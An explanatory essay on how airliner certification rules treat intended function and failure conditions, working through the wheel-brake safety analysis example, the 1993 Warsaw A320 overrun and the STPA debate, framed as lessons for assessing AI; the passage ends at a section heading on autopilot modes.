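# Intended function and failure conditions in aircraft certification, and their use for assessing AI

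## What the aircraft rules ask about function and about failure

In aircraft certification, an aviation authority decides whether a new aircraft design meets legal safety standards. A company that wants to sell a large airliner applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design. The company, known as the applicant, must show that the design complies with every rule that applies. Some rules cover structure or handling in flight, and others cover installed equipment, anything from the brakes and the autopilot to the coffee makers. The applicant must show that this equipment is suited to its job and does it. The applicant must also show that the worse the effects of a failure would be, the rarer those effects are.

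People who assess artificial intelligence face a similar pair of problems, since an AI model can do harm by malfunctioning or by competently doing what someone asked. Aviation law has had provisions on both function and failure for more than half a century. The separation between them is useful but imperfect, and the wording of the rules matters a good deal.

### Rules, guidance and industry standards

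The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The American rules for large aircraft are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European equivalent, CS-25, is a set of certification specifications with largely matching paragraph numbers, so 25.1309 covers the safety of systems in both. Where the two texts differ, an applicant seeking both approvals must meet both or obtain some form of dispensation, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that rewrote much of the American text. Manufacturers complained about that burden while the rule was in draft, and in response the FAA moved much of its wording closer to Europe's.

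Each authority also publishes guidance on how an applicant can show compliance, which the FAA calls an advisory circular (AC) and EASA calls an acceptable means of compliance (AMC). The FAA's guidance for 25.1309 is AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It is not legally binding, and an applicant may propose another method. The FAA can also require more evidence from an applicant who follows the circular if it learns of circumstances in which the circular's method would not achieve compliance.

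The detail comes from industry standards published by SAE International, an engineering society. ARP4761 is a manual of safety-analysis methods, and ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Both authorities accept these methods as valid when an applicant applies them correctly, but neither requires them.

When a design is so novel that the rules contain no adequate standard for it, the FAA issues special conditions, which are rules for that particular design. The FAA applied special conditions on the interaction between control systems and aircraft structure for more than twenty years before it turned them into a general rule in 2024.

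### Suitability for an intended function

Under paragraph 25.1301, each item of installed equipment must be of a kind and design "appropriate to its ...". It must also be labelled with its identity, function or operating limits, and installed according to the limits specified for it.

The paragraph does not define intended function. The applicant states what the equipment is for, and the statement has to be detailed enough for the authority to judge whether the equipment is suitable. For example, a predictive windshear system warns pilots of a sudden change of wind ahead. An applicant who said only that the system "provides weather information" would give the authority very little to judge. It would help much more to state which wind changes the system detects, how far ahead it detects them, and what the pilots should do when they hear the warning. A companion rule, 25.1302, also requires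 that trained pilots be able to safely perform the tasks associated with the equipment's intended function.

Section 25.1301 requires a design to suit its stated function. It places no requirement on the function itself, so a device could suit its stated purpose perfectly and still be a bad thing to have on an aircraft. Other rules have to protect against that.

### Performing as intended

Section 25.1301 deals with function, and 25.1309 deals with both function and failure. Paragraph (a)(1) of 25.1309 requires equipment to perform as intended under the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions. It applies to equipment that certification or operating rules require, and to any other equipment "whose improper functioning would reduce safety".

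The FAA reads those conditions broadly, to include the whole normal operating range in the flight manual, any changes to that range in abnormal or emergency procedures, and outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. The applicant must also consider conditions inside the aircraft, such as vibration, spilled fluid and heat from neighbouring equipment. However, the applicant need only consider outside conditions up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. For evidence, the applicant can use tests, analysis or service experience from comparable aircraft. The applicant should also confirm that the equipment's normal functioning does not disturb other safety-related equipment. This last check addresses harm from working equipment, but only harm caused by interference between systems.

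Paragraph (a)(2) covers everything else on board, such as passenger entertainment and in-flight telephones. This equipment, "functioning normally or abnormally", must not adversely affect the safety of the aircraft or its occupants, and it must not upset the equipment covered by (a)(1). The European wording is that such equipment must not be "a source of danger" in itself. Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft maker, asked the FAA to use the European wording in the American rule. The FAA declined because it considered the two phrases to mean much the same. It explained that an applicant must check whether such equipment affects safety, both when it operates normally and when it fails. Typical dangers are fire, explosion and exposure of passengers to high voltage.

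The rules explicitly address harm from equipment that is working properly, but this language applies to the least important equipment on the aircraft. A video screen, for example, must be harmless when it works. The corresponding text for an autopilot requires it to perform as intended, and whether that performance is safe is left largely to 25.1302 and to rules for particular systems. The difference makes sense because "no effect" is a workable standard for a video screen, which should not affect the flight at all, but not for an autopilot, which exists to affect it.

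The boundary between the two groups of equipment changed in 2024. In the January 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Subpart F—Equipment* (2024) still had a fourth requirement in 25.1301, that every item, including entertainment screens, "function properly when installed". The amendment, in force since 26 September 2024, deleted it. Equipment that matters to safety must still work, but 25.1309(a)(1) now requires this. The FAA can approve a seat-back screen that may not perform as intended if its failure cannot affect safety. Proving that such a screen works costs the manufacturer money and, in the agency's view, does not improve safety. Europe had adopted the working group's version of both paragraphs in 2003.

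Boeing and two trade associations proposed limiting (a)(1) to equipment whose function is necessary for safe operation, because they feared it would otherwise cover items installed for convenience. The FAA refused because the change would have excluded systems whose failure does affect safety. The refusal makes sense, since equipment that an aircraft can do without may still endanger it. In an example from the FAA's own circular, no rule requires an automatic flight system, but its failure may be catastrophic, while position lights are required even though their failure may have only minor effects.

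### Failures, errors and failure conditions

In the circular, the FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that affects a component so that it "no longer functions as intended". The term covers both loss of function, as when the windshear system stops working, and malfunction, as when it gives a false warning. An error is an omission or wrong action by the flight crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures or influence their effects, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

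A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures *or errors* caused or helped to cause. The analyst assesses it in light of the phase of flight, adverse conditions and outside events. EASA's definition leaves out "other people", but EASA tells applicants elsewhere in its guidance to consider them where relevant. The FAA included them with ground staff in mind, such as a mechanic standing near a thrust reverser that moves without warning. A new paragraph of the American rules, § 25.4, classifies failure conditions by severity and by likelihood, while the definitions of failure and error remain in the circular.

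The name "failure condition" is a little misleading, since a failure condition need not involve a failed part. Suppose the engineers who specified the windshear system chose the wrong threshold, so the system gives no warning in a dangerous wind. Every component meets its specification, so nothing has failed in the defined sense. But the requirements contain an error, and errors are among the possible causes of a failure condition, so the analyst can still list the missing warning as a failure condition and classify its severity.

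The words "no longer" in the definition suggest something that once worked and then stopped, which poorly describes a mistake present since the first flight. But the definition does not specify whose intention counts or how specific it has to be, so one could argue that the system did not function as intended because the engineers intended a warning in such a wind.

### How severe and how likely

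Under paragraph 25.1309(b), the more severe a failure condition is, the less probable it must be. The applicant begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function can go wrong and classifies the severity of the effects. This classification sets the highest acceptable probability for each failure condition.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effects | Likelihood allowed | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
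|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers, no extra work for the pilots | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the pilots | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possible injuries in the cabin | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, pilots too overloaded to be reliable, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
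| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The verbal terms have their own legal definitions. A remote failure condition is one that the authority does not expect in the life of each aircraft, but that may occur several times across a number of aircraft of the type. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of the type, and an extremely improbable one should never occur in that combined life. The numbers come from guidance. Each is an average, calculated by dividing the predicted number of occurrences in the life of the fleet by all the hours the fleet will fly. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has an expected count of 0.09 over that period. The applicant need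 not calculate a probability for minor conditions.

A good number alone is not enough for a catastrophic condition. Paragraph (b)(1) also forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, and the designer has to assume that single failures will happen however unlikely they look on paper. This is the fail-safe principle, which is older than the numbers. A further provision deals with latent failures, meaning failures that nobody detects when they occur. A backup that died unnoticed last month leaves the aircraft one failure away from an accident. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must show that more fault tolerance is impractical. The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure may then add up to no more than 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe must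 still be remote once a hidden failure is present. The limits work together. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1,000, the remaining component may fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, since

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

If the remaining component fails ten times as often, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of the hidden failure must fall to 10⁻⁴.

Even this part of the rule covers more than broken equipment. The FAA wants the functional hazard assessment to consider normal system responses to unusual outside factors. For equipment with built-in dangers, such as pressure bottles, the analysis should address normal operation as well as failure. However, it is harder to assign a failure rate to equipment that is working.

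### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one in a billion) looks more scientific than its history warrants. British regulators worked out its basis in the 1960s while certifying Concorde and later completed the calculation in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. The FAA and EASA both give the three-step derivation.

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
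2. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A new design should do no worse, so 10⁻⁷ became the limit for all catastrophic system failure conditions taken together.
3. Nobody can check a combined total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft numerically, which is impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

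EASA admits that the hundred is arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would comply for every one of them but exceed the overall target threefold. The second step sets aside nine-tenths of severe accidents because they had other causes, so the numerical limit was never meant to cover them. A severe accident in which all the equipment worked would belong in that nine-tenths.

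The FAA still keeps the figure because aircraft designed to meet it, using fail-safe methods as well, have proved acceptably safe in service. The agency also stresses that the values are neither forecasts of the accident rate nor targets for it. If experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur, a calculation showing 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable.

The present American failure rule dates from 1970. Before that, authorities judged systems against specific requirements or the fail-safe principle. The FAA first attached numbers to the rule's verbal terms in a 1982 circular, because aircraft were acquiring more functions whose loss would be catastrophic and the systems performing them were becoming more complex. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) replaced that circular. It kept a single probability band, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, for everything between minor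 and catastrophic, while the European authorities kept the British scheme's separate hazardous class. A 2002 American draft split the band at 10⁻⁷, and industry followed the draft for about two decades. The American rule did not include the hazardous class or the explicit ban on catastrophic single failures until the 2024 amendment.

### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out and break, and with enough pumps and enough hours an engineer can estimate how often. Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state, a program does the same thing on its thousandth flight as on its first. If it does the wrong thing, the cause is a mistake that was there from the start. The mistake shows only when a flight produces the circumstances that trigger it, so a bench test cannot give a failure rate for software the way it can for a pump.

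Duplication does not help much either. If two computers each have a one in 100,000 chance of breaking down during an hour's flight, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both occur in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. But if both computers run the same program with the same mistake in it, the circumstances that make one fail make the other fail at the same moment, so the chances cannot be multiplied. The FAA's definition of a single failure covers this case, since it includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent.

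An applicant can look for mistakes in a simple device by testing every state it can be in. For a complex system this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. In these cases the authorities accept development assurance instead. This is planned work meant to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The developers identify the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and then check that the finished system meets them. They also verify that the design keeps faults from spreading.

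The worse the consequences could be, the more of this work the applicant must do. Under the industry's scheme in ARP4754, a function whose failure conditions could be catastrophic receives development assurance level (DAL) A, the strictest. Hazardous conditions lead to level B, major to C, minor to D, and conditions with no safety effect to E. EASA distinguishes levels for functions from levels for the pieces of hardware or software that carry them out, and it lets an applicant take credit for an architecture with independently developed parts when assigning levels. A separate standard, DO-178, describes the work for software.

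A level describes how carefully people worked, so "level A" does not mean "fails once in a billion hours". Checking a program against its written requirements is laborious, but the developers have something definite to compare it with. Deciding whether the requirements are correct and complete is harder, because the developers have to imagine what the aircraft will meet and what the pilots will do. In the windshear example, a flawless check of the program against its specification would have confirmed the wrong threshold.

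### What the pilots need to know

Paragraph 25.1309(c) requires the aircraft and its systems to provide information about unsafe operating conditions in time for the pilots to correct them. It also requires the controls and displays to minimize pilot errors that could create further hazards. An earlier draft of the amendment required the applicant to provide the information. The FAA changed that sentence after Canada's aviation authority pointed out that an applicant might try to comply through manuals or training, when the purpose was to have the aircraft alert the crew.

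The analysis under paragraph (b) often relies on the pilots, because their prompt response can keep a major failure condition from becoming more severe. Neither authority considers it feasible at present to calculate the probability that crew or maintenance staff will make an error. The applicant instead consults pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists, runs simulator or flight tests in complicated cases, and verifies that the warning appears, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably complete the required action in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the applicant may assume in the analysis that people will respond correctly. Otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

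The calculation therefore either counts a pilot's response as certain or leaves it out, so the result depends heavily on the judgement that the response is reasonable. To limit the damage from a wrong judgement, the FAA says applicants should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing, and should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. The loss of a warning is itself a failure condition, and the FAA treats it as major unless the applicant can show otherwise.

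## Aircraft brakes: the failure analysis and the 1993 Warsaw accident

ARP4761, the industry manual of safety-analysis methods, uses the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner as its example. Brakes are a good choice because they can endanger an aircraft by failing to work when needed or by coming on uncommanded. The method has trouble with the 1993 Warsaw accident, in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway after its braking systems stayed locked out for several seconds, although nothing in them had failed.

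### The functional hazard assessment

The analysis starts with functions, which can be identified without knowing what parts the brakes will have. An aircraft must be able to slow down on the ground. Wheel brakes provide much of the braking. Ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing, reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards.

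For each function, the analysts work out what happens if it is lost, with or without a warning, if it works on one side only, or if it operates when nobody has commanded it. They do this for each phase of flight, because the phase can change how serious a failure is. Brakes that come on by themselves jolt the passengers during slow taxiing but are far more dangerous during takeoff, especially above V1, the speed past which the pilots no longer have room to stop and must continue. An aircraft with its wheels braked above V1 may be unable either to take off or to stop in time. The analysis leads to requirements such as the one Nancy Leveson quotes in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, that unwanted braking of all wheels after V1 must have a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. For a five-hour flight, that is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual limit for a catastrophic condition.

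### The preliminary assessment and the fault tree

Engineers then propose a design, and the analysts carry out a preliminary system safety assessment to see whether it could meet the limits. The wheel brakes might have a normal system on one hydraulic supply and an alternate system on another. The analysts' main tool is the fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the events that could produce it below. If any one of several events is enough to cause the condition, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. If the condition requires several events together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the events are independent. A set of failures or events that is enough to make the system fail is called a cutset.

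Suppose the failure condition is the loss of all wheel braking on landing, and the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The normal system fails if its pump, its valve or its control unit fails, and the probabilities per flight are

6 × 10⁻⁵ + 3 × 10⁻⁵ + 1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴.

The alternate system is idle on most flights, so a stuck valve can go unnoticed. If the valve has a 2 × 10⁻⁶ chance of sticking on each flight and mechanics test it every 100 flights, then on average about 50 flights have passed since the last test. The chance that the valve is already stuck is therefore about 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴. The chance of losing both systems is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, one-fiftieth of the limit.

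Now suppose that both hydraulic lines run side by side through the same wheel well, and that once in a million flights a tyre bursts and the debris cuts both lines.

| Design (illustrative figures, per flight) | Both systems fail independently | Debris cuts both lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris left out of the analysis | 10⁻⁸ | Not counted | 10⁻⁸ |
| Lines side by side | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
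| Lines side by side, normal system ten times as reliable | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Lines far apart | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The tyre accounts for 99% of the risk in the second row and puts the design at twice the limit, so better pumps and valves barely help. Moving one of the lines solves the problem, and may cost very little if somebody thinks of it before the aircraft is built.

In American certification, the general rule, 25.1309(b), does not cover single failures in the brake system. The FAA explained in its 2024 rulemaking that a separate brake rule, 25.735(b)(1), already covers them. Two trade associations asked the FAA to exempt all brake failures from the general rule. It refused, so combinations of failures like the one in the first column still need the full analysis.

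### Common causes and the final assessment

Because so much depends on independence, ARP4761 includes a group of studies, called common cause analysis, to check whether systems assumed to be independent really are. *ARP4761A Introduction*, published by AFuzion, an avionics training and consulting company, describes two of them. In zonal safety analysis, analysts examine the aircraft one physical region at a time, looking for poor installation, interference between neighbouring systems and opportunities for maintenance errors. In particular risks analysis, they take one outside event at a time, such as a burst tyre, a fire, a bird strike, lightning or leaking fluid, and trace everything it could damage at once. A third study, common mode analysis, looks for the same mistake repeated in supposedly separate items, such as the same software in two computers. The FAA notes that ARP4761 covers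 incorrect assembly only in common mode analysis.

Once the hardware and software exist, the analysts work back up through the same material. They examine how each part can fail and trace the effects upwards, a technique known as failure modes and effects analysis, then use the results to fill in the fault trees again. The final system safety assessment compares the finished design with the limits set at the start. A diagram in the NASA paper *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* shows this process as a V, with the hazard assessments and preliminary assessments on the way down to hardware and software development, and the verification on the way up. Every fault tree starts from a failure condition listed near the top left of the V, so the later calculations will not cover any condition missing from that list.

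A later version of the brake example in the original 1996 manual appears in AIR6110, another SAE document. In *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2014), Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, a team from Boeing and an Italian research institute, rebuilt the brake system from AIR6110 with formal methods, which use mathematical models precise enough for a computer to check. In a contract-based design, each component comes with a statement of what it guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions.

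Work of this kind has since moved closer to standard practice. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) replaced the 1996 edition. According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers*, the new edition splits the single functional hazard assessment into one for the whole aircraft and one for each system. It also adds preliminary and final safety assessments of the whole aircraft, which the first edition had left undefined. The new methods are model-based safety analysis, in which a computer derives combinations of failures from a model of the system, and cascading effects analysis, which follows a failure as it spreads from one system to others. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* also lists a new appendix on assigning development assurance levels.

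These changes help most with equipment that shares power, data or computers. An aircraft-level assessment is a good place to check whether the spoilers, reversers and brakes all depend on the same signal. Someone analyzing only one of these systems could easily miss that.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an A320 from Frankfurt with 64 passengers and six crew approached Warsaw as a weather front with heavy rain crossed the airport. The official Polish report, published in transcription by the University of Bielefeld (1996), reconstructs the landing second by second.

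Other aircraft had reported windshear, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind then shifted to a tailwind, which flight data showed was 18 knots at touchdown, above the operating limit of 10. The cockpit wind display showed the tailwind, but the pilots did not act on it. At 50 feet, the aircraft's airspeed was 159 knots, nearly 30 above the reference speed for its weight, and its groundspeed was 172 knots.

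The A320 had logic to stop its braking devices from operating in the air. For each device, the conditions were as follows.

| Device | Condition for operating |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each; or the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main gears are compressed |
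| Wheel brakes, normal mode | The wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake control unit |

The report is inconsistent about the last row. Its description of the system says the 72-knot condition does not apply to the brakes, but its account of the accident says the brakes could not work until the wheels reached 72 knots. In both versions, the wheels had to be spinning for the brakes to work.

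To counter a crosswind, the pilot banked slightly to the right and landed on the right wheels first, which compressed the right shock absorber. The left one did not compress for another nine seconds, because at such high speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The spoilers' other condition, wheel speed, did not release them any sooner. Thomas (2018), an engineer who teaches a rival method of hazard analysis, attributes this to the wet runway, where tyres can skim over the water without turning properly. The investigators also found that the aircraft aquaplaned during the landing run.

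The pilots thought both sides were down. The one flying pressed the brake pedals, felt no effect and asked his colleague for help.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance past start of runway | Speed over the ground | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right shock absorber compresses |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left shock absorber compresses and the lock-out ends |
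| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers are fully up |
| About 13 | About 1,830 m | About 136 knots | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. The embankment was not included in the airport's published information. The instructor captain in the right-hand seat died, and so did one passenger, who had probably lost consciousness in the smoke. The other 63 passengers got out.

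We can estimate how much the lock-out mattered from the investigators' figures. The aircraft slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared, and the distance needed to stop from a speed v at a deceleration a is v²/2a. When the left shock absorber compressed, the speed was 79.2 metres per second, so the aircraft needed about 1,490 metres to stop but had only 1,275. If the same deceleration had begun when the pilots selected reverse thrust, it would have needed about 1,695 metres and had 1,690. If it had begun at first contact, the aircraft would have stopped about 200 metres before the end of the runway. The calculation is rough because no device acts instantly and tyres grip poorly while the wings are still producing lift. It suggests that a few seconds of lock-out could determine whether the aircraft stopped in time, though only because the speed and the late touchdown had already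 used up the margin.

The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. They added that design features had limited the use of the braking systems and that the aircraft's manual contained too little about how extra speed lengthens a landing. They thought the crew could and should have abandoned the landing. They also found that pilots had no way to override the lock-out on the spoilers and reversers. Pilots could override the one on the wheel brakes by switching off the anti-skid system, which removed the wheel-speed condition, but nine seconds is very little time to think of that. According to Thomas, Airbus later lowered the load needed on each gear from 6.3 tonnes to 2 tonnes.

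### Which rule could have caught the logic

The A320 dates from the 1980s, so the question here is how the rules in their present wording would treat the same design.

Compliance with 25.1301 depends heavily on how the applicant words the intended function. The spoiler logic suited its function perfectly if that function was to release the spoilers once each gear carried 6,300 kg. If the function was to release them once the aircraft had landed, that load was only a proxy for landing, and at Warsaw it was a poor one. To catch the problem, an authority would have to insist on the second kind of statement.

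Paragraph 25.1309(a)(1) seems to be the requirement that best covers the accident, because the conditions in which equipment must perform as intended include wet runways and crosswinds. Landing on one side first is a normal response to a crosswind, so testing the logic for a crosswind landing on a wet runway could have shown that the spoilers might deploy late. However, the paragraph applies less clearly to the flight on 14 September, which was outside the normal range because its tailwind was well over the limit. An applicant could fairly answer that the system worked acceptably in all the conditions it had to meet, and that the nine-second delay occurred during a landing the crew should have abandoned.

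Losing the means of slowing down on landing is an obvious failure condition, and any competent functional hazard assessment would include it. Its causes, lower in the fault tree, are harder to identify. An analyst looking for them will think of stuck valves and broken switches, which have failure rates. Another possible cause is that the aircraft is on the runway but the left shock absorber has not compressed. In that case no component has failed, and how often it happens depends on weather and piloting. The analyst can still include it in the tree, because a cutset may contain events as well as failures, but only if someone thinks of it.

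Even then, the analyst might have underrated it by treating each device separately. The landing distances in the A320's manual did not rely on the reversers, so losing them alone would look tolerable. At Warsaw, a common cause delayed the spoilers, reversers and wheel brakes together, although nothing had failed. Lift on the wings kept the shock absorber extended, and water on the runway can keep wheels from spinning up, so a fast landing in heavy rain could prevent the aircraft from passing either test for being on the ground.

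Development assurance would not necessarily have helped either, because checking the software against a requirement of 6,300 kg cannot show that 6,300 kg is the wrong figure. Developers look for that kind of error during validation, when they check the requirements themselves.

### Why the devices were locked out at all

Giving pilots unrestricted control of every system would not be a safe response to Warsaw, because a thrust reverser that deploys in flight can make an aircraft uncontrollable. The lock-out exists to prevent that. Engineers distinguish a system's availability, meaning that it works when needed, from its integrity, meaning that it does not do something harmful when it malfunctions. Measures that improve one tend to reduce the other.

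Suppose each main gear has one switch that signals when the gear is carrying weight, and each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the wrong signal (again an illustrative figure). If the logic requires both signals before it releases the reversers, two wrong signals are needed to release them in the air, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. But a wrong signal from either switch can block them on landing, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the logic requires only one signal, the two probabilities are swapped. The designer can reduce both with better switches or more of them, but with any given set of switches, reducing one generally increases the other. The load threshold involves a similar choice. A low threshold releases the reversers sooner after a gentle touchdown but leaves less margin against a false indication that the aircraft has landed.

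The same conflict arose in a 2008 crash in South Carolina, this time after an actual failure. According to Thomas (2020), a tyre burst during a Learjet 60's takeoff run, and the debris damaged sensors on the landing gear. The pilots tried to stop, but the damaged sensors indicated that the aircraft was flying, so the control system blocked reverse thrust and increased forward thrust. The accident shows why particular risks analysis includes burst tyres. But an analyst who asked only whether the debris could make the reversers deploy in flight would have missed the danger, which was that they would not deploy on the ground.

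The American rule on reversers, 25.933, deals only with integrity. It used to require the applicant to show that the aircraft stayed controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. Since 2024 the applicant may instead show that such a deployment is extremely improbable, on the assumption that the aircraft would not survive it. The FAA had already accepted this reliability approach for years through individual findings of equivalent safety. A consultancy objected to the new option, citing three recent incidents. The FAA replied that these were component failures or false indications and that no reverser had deployed. A reverser did deploy in flight on a FedEx MD-11 in June 2023, after the comment period had closed, but the FAA had not certified that aircraft's reversers by the reliability approach.

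Transport Canada, the Canadian authority, pointed out that designers often have to balance availability and integrity, and it asked the FAA to say in both 25.933 and 25.1309(b) that applicants should consider the two together. The FAA agreed that availability matters but did not change the text, because it thought 25.1309(a)(1) and an engine-installation rule, 25.901(b)(2), already covered the point.

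That reply is legally correct, but it leaves two parts of one design decision under different requirements. Unwanted deployment has a limit of one in a billion per flight hour and a detailed method for showing compliance, while working on landing is covered only by a general duty to perform as intended, with no numerical target. An engineer who has to trade one against the other will tend to favour the requirement with a number, and the applicant's paperwork may never show that there was a trade-off. This is a weakness in the way the rules separate function from failure, and Transport Canada was right to raise it.

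### A rival method on the same brakes

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, regards cases like Warsaw as evidence that traditional analysis is too narrow, because it treats an accident as a chain of failures and so produces requirements about reliability. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts first decide what losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including pilots and computers, and of the information that comes back. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would be dangerous. Finally, they look for ways this could happen, including ways that don't involve a failed part.

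In rough outline, an analyst applying the procedure to the Warsaw logic would start with the command to raise the spoilers and note that withholding it during a landing run is dangerous. The analyst would then find that the control unit might withhold it because its information about landing comes from the shock absorbers and the wheels, and both can give readings typical of flight while the aircraft is on the runway. This analysis is easy to write down when one already knows about the accident.

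In 2014 Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA to ARP4761's own wheel brake example. They concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process left out, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations (quoted in the mailing-list message *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*). A later paper on the same example, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argues that automation has become so complex that flawed requirements and harmful interactions are now much harder to spot. The ARP4761 process produced failure conditions and limits on their probability, as it was designed to. STPA gives no probabilities, so an applicant using only STPA would still have to show that ordinary brake failures are rare enough.

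The comparison is limited because it set STPA against a worked example in a manual, as the engineer Matthew Squair pointed out at the time. Such examples are simplified for readability, and engineers on a real project might well find a hazard that the example omits. Ladkin (2014), who had transcribed the Warsaw report, answered that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods. He was wary of generalising from it, but he agreed that engineers need something better than the traditional methods.

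Defenders of ARP4761 have a stronger reply than Squair's. The functional hazard assessment begins with functions and effects, so it can list late spoiler deployment without anyone knowing what would cause it. The definition of a failure condition includes errors. The companion standard, ARP4754, requires developers to validate their requirements, and a requirement that locks out the brakes in a legitimate landing is incorrect. According to *Release of ARP4754B*, by the engineering consultancy DMD Solutions, the changes in the 2023 edition also include an emphasis on finding and mitigating unintended behaviours. SAE International's *AIR6218A Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* recommends using the hazard assessments and preliminary assessments to identify where such behaviours could arise.

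This reply shows that the traditional process can identify hazards that involve no failure, but it is much weaker against the claim that the process often misses them. An engineer can record the Warsaw scenario under a heading only after thinking of it, and a fault tree does little to prompt that thought. STPA's questions about withheld commands and misleading feedback prompt it fairly directly. Whether they do so reliably for ordinary teams working to a deadline is an empirical matter.

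*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on an FAA-sponsored project with about 20 FAA specialists and others from EASA, NASA, the Brazilian authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. The organisers compared the results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known about. The participants had found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. One participant remarked that a certified system, "working as intended, without any failure, can behave in an unsafe way".

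Hiding the known problems until the end makes this better evidence than the wheel brake comparison, but it is still some way from a fair test of STPA. Most of the published findings are survey answers from people who had just taken a course in the method, and one of the two authors is a leading teacher of it. The projects were small, and nobody used STPA for a full certification. The report, which is not a statement of FAA policy, says that a team needs an experienced facilitator to use STPA well and that the FAA has no guidance on how to review the results. Some participants also said that a company that finds a new hazard with a more searching method has little reason to tell the authority, because the discovery may delay its certificate.

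The rules don't prevent an applicant from using STPA now, and the 2023 edition of SAE International's ARP4761 states that other processes may be equally effective. SAE has also published a recommended practice on STPA for any industry, *J3187_202305 System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2023), and a standard, *J3307_202503 System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025).

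Guidance specific to civil aircraft has been harder to agree on. The SAE committee responsible for ARP4761 and ARP4754 drafted AIR6913, on using STPA alongside both as a supplement to the existing process. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reports that 48 of the 80 members who voted approved the draft. That was 60%, and the draft needed 75%. All 32 opponents had proposed wording they would accept, and the drafters were meeting monthly to work through it.

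## Autopilot modes and the rule on equipment used by pilots

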